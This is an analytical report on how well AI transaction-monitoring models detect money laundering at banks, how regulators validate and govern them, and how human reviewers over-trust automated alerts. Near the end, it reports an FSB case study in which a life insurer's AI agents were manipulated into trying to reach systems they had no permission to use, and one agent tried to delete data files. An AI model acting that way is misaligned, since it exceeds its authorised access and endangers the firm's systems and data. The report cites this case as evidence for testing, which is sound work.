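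It is also unclear how much crime HSBC found. The bank claims on its website to find "two to four times more financial crime", but Nish Ranatunga, its head of financial crime risk models, described the gain in terms of reports. O’Donogue (2025), in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, quotes Ranatunga as saying that the bank was finding more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as under the old rules, and that this was "not just because of the machine learning capability". Katkov (2023), in *HSBC*, a profile for the research firm Celent, likewise cites the number of alerts and the share that led to a report. Katkov also mentions a potentially stronger test, in which HSBC checks that the model outperforms a country's existing system before launching there, but gives no figures from those tests.

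The second set of results comes from the digital bank that screens applicants' photographs. In one instance, the bank linked more than 200 accounts to a syndicate through signs such as a similar moving vehicle, similar furniture or customers holding several phones. HKMA says the bank's detection of mule accounts rose by 30% and its transaction-monitoring alerts fell by 25%, largely because it stopped criminals before they could open an account.

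HKMA gives no starting numbers or dates for these figures. The first version was in use by about September 2025, which left at most a year of results before the report. The bank had also seen mule activity rising across the industry. If 30% more mules applied for accounts, the bank could have caught 30% more of them without getting any better at it. Rising crime would not explain the fall in alerts, so the tool probably did help. But it added a new check on applicants and did not replace the bank's monitoring rules, so it is weak evidence about AI-based transaction monitoring. HKMA also gives no figure for honest applicants the bank turned away. Early versions were only 65% to 70% accurate, and HKMA says this improved but not by how much.

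In the third case, a large bank used machine learning to look for shell companies, which have little or no real business, among its commercial customers. The model raised 42% of customers from medium risk, the rating under the bank's rules, to high risk. HKMA does not say which group of customers this percentage refers to, though it can hardly be the whole commercial portfolio. The bank escalated 70% of the re-rated customers for investigation and ended its relationship with 40% over financial crime concerns. The 40% may refer only to the customers it investigated, in which case the bank dropped 28% of those re-rated.

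A bank can drop a customer without proving a crime, so some of those companies may have been honest, and the guilty ones may have opened accounts elsewhere. There is also no comparison with medium-risk customers whom the model did not re-rate. If the bank had investigated a random group of them just as closely, dropping 35% would mean the model had added very little, while dropping 2% would make the model look excellent.

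### A million customers

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its fixed rules flag 30% of the launderers and 2% of the honest customers. A new model flags 60% of the launderers and 0.8% of the honest customers. These invented numbers illustrate what results like HSBC's could mean in practice.

| | Fixed rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Launderers flagged | 300 | 600 |
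| Honest customers flagged | 19,980 | 7,992 |
| Total alerts | 20,280 | 8,592 |
| Precision | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| Launderers missed | 700 | 400 |

The model finds twice as many launderers and spares about 12,000 honest customers a review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes that each alert takes an hour to review, so the model also saves nearly 11,700 hours, or the work of about seven full-time analysts. But 93% of its alerts are still false, and it misses 400 launderers.

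This model cuts false positives by exactly 60% and doubles detection, so HSBC's headline would describe it accurately. The same headline would also fit a bank whose recall rose from 3% to 6%, which would still miss 940 of its 1,000 launderers. Ratios like these measure how much a system has improved but not how good it is now. A large ratio can even mean that the old system was poor. If a bank really finds four times as many launderers as before, and their number hasn't changed, its old system caught at most a quarter of them.

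The rarity of laundering also makes some common test scores misleading. In this example, a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9% of customers. Another measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen launderer higher than a randomly chosen honest customer. The Rwandan study, which also assumes that about one case in 1,000 is criminal, warns that a model can do well on ROC-AUC and still produce more false alerts than a team could handle. It therefore also reports how much laundering a model finds when at least 90% of its alerts are correct, and how much it finds among the highest-scoring few per cent.

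### Why banks don't know their recall

The example is easy to score because it specifies who the launderers are. A real bank has only labels (the recorded answers for past cases), most of which come from its own analysts. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), several of whose authors work for the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, describes suspicious activity reports as noisy labels that often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. Confirmed cases are rare, and the bank has no label at all for the vast majority of customers because nobody has investigated them.

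It is tempting to treat those customers as innocent. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) instead treats them as unknown. If p is the probability that a case is truly fraudulent, and η is the share of frauds that investigators never confirm, then:

probability of a confirmed fraud = (1 − η) × p

Suppose the bank with a million customers has confirmed 300 launderers. The total would be the same whether it had found every launderer, missed 70% of 1,000, or missed 99% of 30,000. The paper tries to estimate η from the data, but it assumes that every fraud has the same chance of going unconfirmed. This is unlikely for money laundering. Analysts mostly see the customers whom the monitoring system flags, so the bank will keep missing launderers who know how to avoid its rules.

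Poor labels can make a model look better or worse than it is. If a bank tests a model against its old reports, the model's score rises when it repeats the analysts' past judgements, including the wrong ones, and falls when it flags a launderer whom everyone had overlooked, because the test counts that as a false positive.

A bank can estimate how many launderers its system misses by investigating a random sample of the customers it did not flag, but even a large sample gives an imprecise estimate. In the example, the rules leave 979,720 customers unflagged, including 700 launderers. If the bank investigated 10,000 of them, about half as many cases as its normal alerts produce, it would expect to find seven launderers. If it found seven, the 95% confidence interval for the total missed would run from about 275 to 1,410, which would put recall somewhere between 18% and 52%. Even that assumes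 that its analysts recognise every launderer they investigate. The bank would also have investigated nearly 10,000 innocent people solely because they were in the sample. Banks understandably seldom do this, but without such samples nobody can tell whether a new model has raised recall from 30% to 60% or from 3% to 6%.

### Why more reports can mean less information

When true recall is unknown, the number of suspicious activity reports can be a bad substitute, though it is a natural one and HSBC's staff have used it. The economist Előd Takáts showed why in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). In his model, a bank risks a fine if it fails to report a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering, but pays no penalty for reporting an honest customer. If the fine is high enough, the safest policy is to report everything, and investigators then learn nothing from the fact that the bank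 has reported someone.

In the model, the bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal about a transaction, and the signal is correct with probability δ. It then decides whether to pay to file a report. The government can investigate any transaction, reported or not, but investigations are costly, so it wants to concentrate on the suspicious ones.

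With a very low fine, the bank doesn't monitor. With a moderate one, it monitors and reports only when the signal is high, which is what the government wants. With a very high fine, it monitors but reports the low signals too. As the fine rises, the probability of a successful prosecution increases, then falls back to its level when the bank wasn't monitoring. At that point society is worse off than with no fine, because the bank is paying for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

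For some moderate fine to work, filing must be expensive enough relative to monitoring. If m is the cost of monitoring, c the cost of filing a report and α the share of transactions that are criminal, the condition is:

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

AI can make over-reporting easier to prevent by improving detection, or harder by making filing cheaper. Suppose one transaction in 1,000 is criminal and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A moderate fine can work as long as monitoring costs no more than about eight times as much as filing. If AI makes the signal right 95% of the time, the limit rises to about 18 times. But if AI also cuts the cost of filing by 90%, the limit falls to 1.8 times the original filing cost. Unless monitoring also becomes much cheaper, the bank may be more likely to report everything despite better detection.

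Takáts warned that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and so cause this problem. That prospect is now realistic. The US Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026) reports that participants at the second Treasury roundtable listed suspicious activity reports among the most valuable uses of AI. Takáts proposed lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that report well. FinCEN's 2026 proposal to reserve enforcement mostly for significant or systemic failures is a step toward the last of these, though FinCEN is also offering credit for AI.

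The American figures Takáts collected fit his theory. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines increased and money laundering prosecutions declined from a peak in 1999. But prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001. An Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), offers some evidence against the theory. It compared reporting before and after inspections, using other banks to allow for general trends. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

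The Italian result suggests that a supervisor can get more useful information by pressuring banks, but banks might still over-report if fines were heavier or reports were much cheaper to produce. HSBC's doubling of reports could therefore reflect much better detection, a greater willingness to report, or both. Knowing what the police did with the reports would help separate these explanations, but banks mostly lack that information.

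### Tests on real and simulated crime

The most informative recent test on real customers comes from OCBC, a Singaporean bank. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built by the bank's staff that scores customers on 280 features, such as how quickly money passes through an account and how recent activity compares with the past six months. A language model then turns the ten features that most influenced a score into an explanation for the analyst. Analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mule accounts, up from 61% with the old rules. The number of alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month, so confirmed mule accounts rose from about 129 to about 269 a month.

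This is stronger evidence than HKMA's case studies. OCBC published its method, and some of its training labels came from police orders to seize funds, which are better evidence of crime than a bank's own suspicion. The number of alerts and the share that analysts confirmed both rose, so the improvement did not come merely from flagging only the most obvious cases. The old rules' precision was also far higher than the 1.5% in the million-customer example, which suggests that finding mules among a ranked list of likely cases is easier than finding launderers in general.

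It is still a bank's assessment of its own product, and it compares the new system with its predecessor without a control group. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had seen the model's explanations, which may have influenced them. Some of the features count police orders the customer had already received or connections to people the bank had already reported, so part of the model's success may come from finding customers close to known cases. To get enough examples of honest customers, Zhang and colleagues added people from the unlabelled population, a few of whom may well have been mules. The share of alerts that analysts confirm also does not account for the mules that neither system flagged.

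In an older test at the Norwegian bank DNB, a machine-learning model reduced manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases, according to the review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025). A bank could reasonably accept that trade-off if it used the time it saved to look for laundering elsewhere. If it only cut staff, it would be missing a fifth of the suspicious cases in exchange for lower costs.

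Central banks have avoided the label problem by simulating crimes. For Project Hertha, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, worked with the Bank of England to create artificial data on 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. They planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types in the data, so they knew which accounts were illicit. In the BIS's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, banks working alone found 44% of illicit accounts. They found 49% when they could also use risk scores from the payment system's operator, which sees transfers between banks. For types of laundering absent from the models' training data, the share rose from 33% to 41%.

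Hertha measured what banks gained from information about the wider payment network. The banks used machine learning in both arrangements, so the project did not test AI against fixed rules. An earlier project, Aurora, made its comparison with banks that used rules and worked in isolation. BIS reported that Aurora potentially detected up to three times as much complex laundering and cut false positives by up to 80%. Some of that gain may have come from combining data between banks rather than from replacing rules with AI. Requiring each bank to adopt AI would not combine their data.

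Hertha's success rates would also look less impressive if a smaller share of accounts were illicit. The designers made 1% of accounts illicit and let each system flag 1%, so about 44% of the banks' flags must have been correct. If one account in 1,000 were illicit and the model had the same error rates, only about 7% of its flags would be correct, about the same as in the million-customer example.

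The most important result for the case in favour of AI may be the poor performance of unsupervised models, which look for unusual behaviour without examples of past crime. Using the payment system's data, they found 6% of illicit accounts, and between 92% and 95% of their flags were false. Models trained on known cases found 39%, and did better even on new types of laundering. Hertha's results suggest that AI's ability to find what nobody has told it to look for still depends heavily on good examples of past crime. Promoters often describe AI as having this ability, and May described HSBC's system in almost those words. Banks get good examples only if somebody tells them which suspicions were right. A supervisor might improve detection more by arranging that feedback than by asking for another adoption plan.

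Östman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a public benchmark of 100,000 simulated accounts at 12 institutions. Their models performed worse as they received fewer labels. Even with 60% of the labels and data from every institution, an average of only about 15% of the accounts flagged were launderers when the models were set to find most of them. The figure is low partly because the benchmark's designers made the data difficult enough to imitate the very high false-positive rates of real monitoring systems. In another experiment, the simulated launderers changed their methods halfway through. Detection generally worsened as the test period moved further from the training period, although it recovered for a while because the new schemes began with the same steps as the old ones. The experiment did not test fixed rules, which might have done even worse, and its launderers, unlike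 real ones, did not learn from being caught.

More recent benchmarks have not solved the problem. *TRACK* (November 2026) tested detection methods on two artificial banking datasets, a Bitcoin dataset and a private dataset from a real interbank settlement network. None of the datasets had independently checked case labels. Researchers can measure recall precisely on artificial data, where they created the crimes themselves, but not on real customers, because they don't know how many are guilty.

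On this evidence, a large bank with plenty of past cases can probably catch more laundering with a good model than with its old rules, and with fewer false alerts. It is much less clear what would happen at a bank that adopted AI only because its supervisor wanted it to. About 170 people worked on HSBC's system, according to Katkov, and more than two years passed between the first trial of the technology and its use in Britain. A small bank has fewer staff and fewer confirmed cases to learn from. Participants at the second Treasury roundtable said access to data and its cost particularly constrained smaller firms, and some suggested regulators set up a shared environment where firms could pool data and test AI tools. A requirement would affect small banks most, since HSBC started using AI without one.

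## Testing a model under a deadline

A bank that adopts AI at its supervisor's urging still has to check whether the model works. Model risk is the chance of harm from a model that is wrong, or from a sound model that people use wrongly. A model that monitors for money laundering is wrong if, for example, it has learned to give low scores to a kind of laundering that analysts wrongly cleared in the past. A sound model can do harm if the bank trains it on personal accounts and then applies it to small companies. Banks look for both faults through validation, in which people independent of the model's builders test it before it goes live and continue testing it afterwards.

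### From the first data check to a way back

Validators usually start with the data. If a bank keeps its prepaid cards on a separate, unconnected ledger, a launderer who uses them will look to the model like a customer with little activity. In its June 2026 report, the HKMA found that the largest challenge at one regional bank was getting old systems to communicate with new ones, partly because each business had its own definitions and data standards. Validators also look for leakage, where an input gives away the answer. If the training records show which accounts the bank has restricted, the model will learn that restricted accounts are suspicious and score very well in tests. But the bank restricted those accounts only after investigating them, so in live use the field will still be empty when the model has to assess an account.

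In back-testing, the bank runs the model on past cases kept out of the training data, preferably from a later period, and counts how many known launderers the model flags. This is fairly quick because the outcomes are already on file. Validators also check whether the factors behind a score make sense. It is reassuring if the student with HK$240,000 scores highly because of the eleven new payers, but if the score is high because she is nineteen, the model may also flag first-year students across the city.

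Back-testing cannot reveal launderers nobody caught, so analysts also need to investigate a random sample of customers below the alert threshold. Thousands of these investigations may find only a few launderers.

The bank can then run both the old rules and the new model on the same live customers for some months. The customers flagged only by the old rules matter most for safety, because the bank will lose those alerts when it switches. Before anyone turns the rules off, validators should find out why the model did not flag these customers. The bank needs enough analysts to work through both sets of alerts, and it cannot make real cases arrive sooner. Police confirmation may take much longer than the bank's own investigation, if it comes at all.

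At sign-off, the validators report what they found, and someone with authority approves the model, rejects it or limits its use, for example to retail customers. This step protects the bank only if the validators can refuse without damaging their careers.

Testing continues after launch because customers and criminals change, which can make a model less accurate. Statisticians call this drift. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of customers in each score band at launch (e) with the share now (a), and adds up the results for all the bands:

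index = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Suppose 90% of customers had low scores at launch, 9% had medium scores and 1% had high ones, and the shares are now 85%, 12% and 3%. The index is about 0.03. Under a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, yet the share of high-scoring customers has tripled. Because laundering is so rare, the bank has to watch the top band separately. Even then, the index won't reveal launderers who have learned to look ordinary. To find them, the bank needs newly confirmed cases or another sample from below the threshold.

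Finally, the bank needs a way to switch back to the old rules. It has to keep those rules, their data feeds and some staff who understand them, and decide in advance what would trigger a return, such as alerts falling by half for no known reason. It should also rehearse the switch, since a fallback that nobody has tried may not work.

| Step | What mainly sets its pace | Likely effect of a deadline |
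|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Number of old systems to connect | The bank launches with some products missing |
| Back-testing | Preparation of past cases | Little |
| Sampling below the threshold | Analysts' time | A smaller sample, or none |
| Parallel running | Arrival and investigation of real cases | A shorter run that ends on the due date |
| Sign-off | Validators' time and authority | Approval with faults left for later |
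| Drift monitoring | Work that continues after launch | The bank starts it late |
| Way to switch back | Cost of keeping two systems | The bank retires the old rules early |

The last column is inferred from the assumption that a bank short of time will cut the steps that use the most staff or calendar time and produce the least visible progress. No published study seems to have tested this directly by comparing validation at banks with and without a regulatory deadline.

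The available evidence is indirect. HKMA says the digital bank developed its photograph-screening tool in three months partly because of "streamlined governance". A large bank in the same report worked in short cycles, partly to keep the support of the executives who controlled its budget, and described its approach as "fail fast". It also put its models through formal governance. In both cases the pressure that HKMA describes came from inside the bank, and neither bank said it had skipped a test. Nigeria's central bank allowed more time in its final standards than in its draft, which suggests it came to think 12 months was too short.

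A regulator can also slow a bank down by asking for proof first, and the global bank in HKMA's report had to satisfy several regulators. A deadline may even improve validation if the regulator asks for evidence of testing by the same date. The risk is greatest where the regulator can easily see whether a bank has installed a system but not whether it has tested the system well.

### How many cases a test needs

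A simple calculation shows how long a proper comparison can take. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its new model has a different recall from its old rules. It collects a separate sample of confirmed launderers for each system and counts how many each one flagged. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size it cares about (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two recall rates, the number of confirmed cases it needs for each system is roughly:

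n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Showing that recall has doubled from 30% to 60% takes about 40 confirmed cases per system. A bank that confirms ten cases a month could collect those for its new model in four months. Large improvements are therefore fairly easy to demonstrate if the bank has cases it can trust.

Losses in recall are harder to detect. A model trained mostly on mule accounts could double the bank's overall recall and still be worse than the old system at finding, say, laundering through false trade invoices. If recall for that type of crime fell from 80% to 70%, the bank would need about 290 cases per system to detect the drop. At ten cases a month, collecting them for the new system would take 29 months, even if the bank already had enough for the old one. That is longer than the 18 months Nigeria's commercial banks have to install their systems.

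Stopping the test after six months instead of 18 would cut the bank's chance of detecting the fall from about 60% (with 180 cases per system) to about 25%. The bank may then report "no significant difference", and its board may mistake this for evidence that the new model is as good as the old rules.

Proving that a new system is at least as good as the old one also takes many cases. If both systems have a true recall of 80%, the bank needs about 250 cases per system to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more, and about 1,000 per system to rule out a drop of five points or more. HKMA does not say how many cases the global bank used to satisfy its regulators on this point, or how large a drop they would have tolerated.

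A bank can often manage with fewer cases by testing both systems on the same ones. The number it needs then depends on how often the systems disagree. Suppose recall has fallen from 80% to 70%. If, out of every 100 launderers, the new model misses ten whom the old rules caught and catches none whom they missed, the bank needs just under 80 cases, or about eight months' worth. If the new model misses 15 whom the old rules caught but catches five whom they missed, the bank needs about 155 cases, or nearly 16 months' worth. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, testing both on the same cases doesn't reduce the number needed.

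If the confirmed cases in the paired test come mainly from the old rules' alerts, the old rules will appear to have almost perfect recall, because the launderers they missed are not in the sample. For a fair comparison, the bank needs cases that came to light in other ways, such as police orders or victims' complaints. A large Hong Kong bank can probably gather these faster than most, since the police tell banks about suspicious accounts through their joint taskforce.

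The bank could also test the model on several years of stored cases. This is the best way to avoid the 29-month wait for new ones, and a large bank with good records could perhaps finish the test in weeks. But stored cases show how the model would have handled past crime, and HKMA urges banks to adopt AI mainly because criminals' methods are changing. A small bank may never confirm 290 cases of one type, however long its deadline.

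### How the American guidance changed

For fifteen years, American regulators gave banks detailed guidance on validating models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued it in April 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had relied on models that badly underestimated losses under stress.

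The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the revised guidance with the 2011 version. In 2011 the regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year and suggested linking validators' pay to how critically they examined models. A bank that bought a model was supposed to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed it, validate the model independently and have a plan in case the vendor's service failed. The guidance was not law, but the regulators repeatedly described it in terms of "supervisory expectations", so ignoring it would have been risky for a bank.

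In April 2021 the agencies explained how these principles applied to AML systems. They did not count as a model a simple tool that flags transactions on a single factor, and they left each bank to decide which of its other systems were models. They also said that the 2011 guidance was non-binding.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew both documents and issued a shorter, looser replacement. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies set no frequency for validation. They still expect sufficiently independent people to challenge a model, but no longer discuss in detail how to secure that independence. They consider it sound practice to understand a vendor's model and monitor its results, but do not explicitly ask for a contingency plan. That omission could matter a good deal if many banks depend on the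 same vendor.

The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Ten days earlier, FinCEN had proposed to count a bank's use of AI in its favour when deciding on enforcement. Although a bank might reasonably conclude that regulators wanted more AI and less paperwork, the guidance still covers a learned model that scores customers, because such a model is neither generative nor agentic. The agencies note that models built to meet regulatory requirements generally carry more risk than others.

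The new definition of a model also excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that replaces simple rules with a scoring model therefore brings its monitoring within the guidance. The guidance does not apply if the bank then adds a tool that drafts reports or an agent that investigates alerts, yet the usual tests fit these tools worst. Validators cannot calculate recall for a paragraph of text, so they have to check its statements against the file, and repeat the test because the tool may produce something different next time. If a draft describes the student's eleven payers as classmates, somebody has to notice that the file doesn't say that.

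Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, gave the regulators' reasons in a speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (Bowman, 2026). She said supervisors had gradually expanded the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" and applied it in unintended ways. She expected other risk-management and governance practices to cover generative and agentic AI "in ways that will encourage ongoing innovation", and wanted to ensure guidance did not stop smaller banks from using new technology. An OCC press release (2026) presented the change as part of a wider effort to "reduce unnecessary burden".

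The American Banker piece criticises the new guidance but agrees that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to large language models had created uncertainty and was slowing thoughtful deployment. It objects that the agencies removed a framework that did not fit without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents, and banks will have to guess what answer is good enough. It also warns that when several agents work in sequence, each may build on the errors of the one before. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, is more sympathetic to the agencies. It says the old guidance was designed to fight the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises the risk of not using models at all.

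The agencies stated that failing to follow the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) adds the word "alone", so a bank that skipped validation and also missed a laundering network could still be criticised. The agencies reserve the right, in a footnote to the guidance, to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative and agentic tools also remain subject to the general risk management and governance expectations that apply to every bank. The Bank Secrecy Act still requires an independent audit function to test each bank's AML programme, although the audit need not validate a particular model.

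These duties give a supervisor grounds to act after something has gone wrong, but they are much less useful to a validator deciding how many cases to test or how long to keep the old system. Without an agreed standard, the validator also has a harder time telling an impatient executive that the bank isn't ready.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not done so by early December 2026. In September they proposed new guidance on a related subject, managing the risks of outside suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026), and in November they extended the comment period.

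By June, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In October, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat urged the federal regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. The senator warned that those policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

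On 4 November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following a presidential order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. In the framework, OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge a system more by the consequences of failure than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

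The framework covers many of the steps that the April guidance left open for these tools. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to how serious a failure would be, how fast the system changes and how much its output varies. For the most consequential uses, a bank may also document and test how it would suspend the system and recover. All of these steps are optional, because the OCC sets no expectations for banks in the framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) notes that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Banks still have good reason to read the framework, since their examiners have read it.

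### Adoption ahead of governance

HKMA acknowledges that banks' controls have not kept up with their use of AI. It reported in June 2026 that more than half of financial institutions use AI in their risk functions, while "fewer than one third operate fully integrated model governance frameworks". If both figures describe the same institutions, more than one in six use AI in their risk functions without such a framework.

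The basis for this claim is unclear. HKMA cites no survey and does not give the number of institutions, the date or the country. Elsewhere in the report, it says that a majority of Hong Kong banks reported using AI in risk or compliance. It had also collected feasibility studies and plans from large banks, so the figures may come from these sources. HKMA also doesn't define "fully integrated". A bank could validate its monitoring model well and still not count as fully integrated because its business and compliance staff report to separate committees. The claim is useful mainly as an admission by a regulator that favours adoption.

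A Deloitte survey quoted by American Banker shows a similar gap. Nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. The survey compares future plans with present controls, so it exaggerates the problem if companies improve their controls before launch. It also covers companies in general rather than banks.

HKMA wants banks to strengthen governance as they adopt more AI. It asks them to set up joint committees of business and control staff, have their boards approve a statement of how much AI risk the bank will accept, monitor models for drift and bias in real time, and run scenario tests every year. (The OCC, by contrast, told its examiners that banks need no separate risk appetite for AI.) But HKMA also describes "limiting model risk" as part of an older mindset of compliance and control, which it calls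 essential even as it asks banks to move towards "structured curiosity" and accept "controlled failure" in safe test environments. This is sensible advice for a sandbox, but in live monitoring a bank may not find out that its model has failed, because a launderer the model misses produces no alert.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has published the broadest international advice. It put twelve practices out for consultation on 10 June 2026 in FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026):

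1. Strategy: the board and senior managers keep the use of AI in line with the firm's business and its appetite for risk.
2. Accountability: the firm makes clear who is responsible for AI and its risks.
3. Risk framework: it adds AI to its existing risk management and documents where it uses AI.
4. Adaptability: it updates its skills and controls as the technology changes.
5. Risk assessment: it judges how important and how risky each use is, both at the start and later.
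6. Selection: it chooses a model that suits the task, the technical needs and the risk.
7. Data: it keeps the data for training, testing and live use accurate, complete and secure.
8. Explainability: it learns how far it can explain each model, and considers a clearer model or extra controls where the explanation is poor.
9. Performance: it tests and monitors each use in proportion to the risk.
10. Human oversight: it matches supervision by people to the system's risk and autonomy.
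11. Security: it includes AI in its cyber-security tests and shares information about threats.
12. Suppliers: it manages its dependence on outside providers, including what happens if a service stops.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it kept the twelve practices and added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects more of large firms than of small ones, and more when the use is critical.

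Bowman chairs the FSB committee responsible for this work, which addressed generative and agentic AI less than eight weeks after the American agencies had left both out of their guidance as too new. Regulators could evidently write general principles for testing these tools, even if detailed rules would soon have gone out of date.

The FSB is more neutral than HKMA on whether firms should adopt AI. In its press release, FSB (2026) said that it did not intend to influence decisions to adopt a particular AI technology. Its practice on selection would let a bank keep its fixed rules if they suited the task. But the FSB warned in its consultation report that not adopting AI may limit a firm's ability to manage risks such as fraud. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed this but did not want regulators to turn the practices into prescriptive rules. Better Markets,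 a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also agreed in its *Response to Consultation* that failing to adopt AI can create risk, especially in detecting financial crime. Agreement between such different groups makes the point more credible, but it does not help a bank decide how much testing is enough before it switches to AI.

In one of the FSB's case studies, a large life insurer discovered during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent attempted to delete data files. Back-testing on old cases would probably have missed this, because nobody in those cases would have been trying to mislead an agent.

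## Human reviewers who trust the system too much

Testing before launch will not find every fault in a model, so regulators also count on people to catch its mistakes once it is in use. The FSB made human oversight one of its twelve practices, and Nigeria's central bank lets software close an alert without human review only under narrow conditions. The HKMA expects analysts to record a reason for every decision. All of this assumes that reviewers notice when the system is wrong. Psychologists began testing that assumption on pilots and students decades ago, and the results are not very reassuring.

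Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for themselves. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on a wrong output. An analyst might close the account of a student who really was collecting money for a group trip, because the model gave her a high score. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

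### Experiments in the cockpit

Skitka measured both errors with a simple flight simulator in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to mention six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

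Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to report, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. On average, they guessed that its instructions were right 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%. People can evidently think a system is mediocre and still follow its instructions, so reminding reviewers to be sceptical may not change much.

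Students who had the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A bank that adopts AI could likewise get more cases right overall while missing some that its analysts used to catch. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the missed cases are.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students during training that they must verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not significantly change the number of unannounced events they missed.

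Professional pilots made these errors too. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be held accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though this may only be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to be careful. Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing cues that they would have expected. This is a problem for a supervisor that judges review by reading the file, since an analyst could sincerely describe evidence that nobody saw.

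In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They thought that training and instructions could not prevent it. People monitored automation worst when other tasks competed for their attention.

### Newer systems and more expert reviewers

Automation bias persists with newer technology than those experiments used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. An analyst can often close a case at once by agreeing with a model, but has to gather evidence and write an argument to disagree.

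In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants judged pretrial cases with and without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants anchored on the score, but it did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

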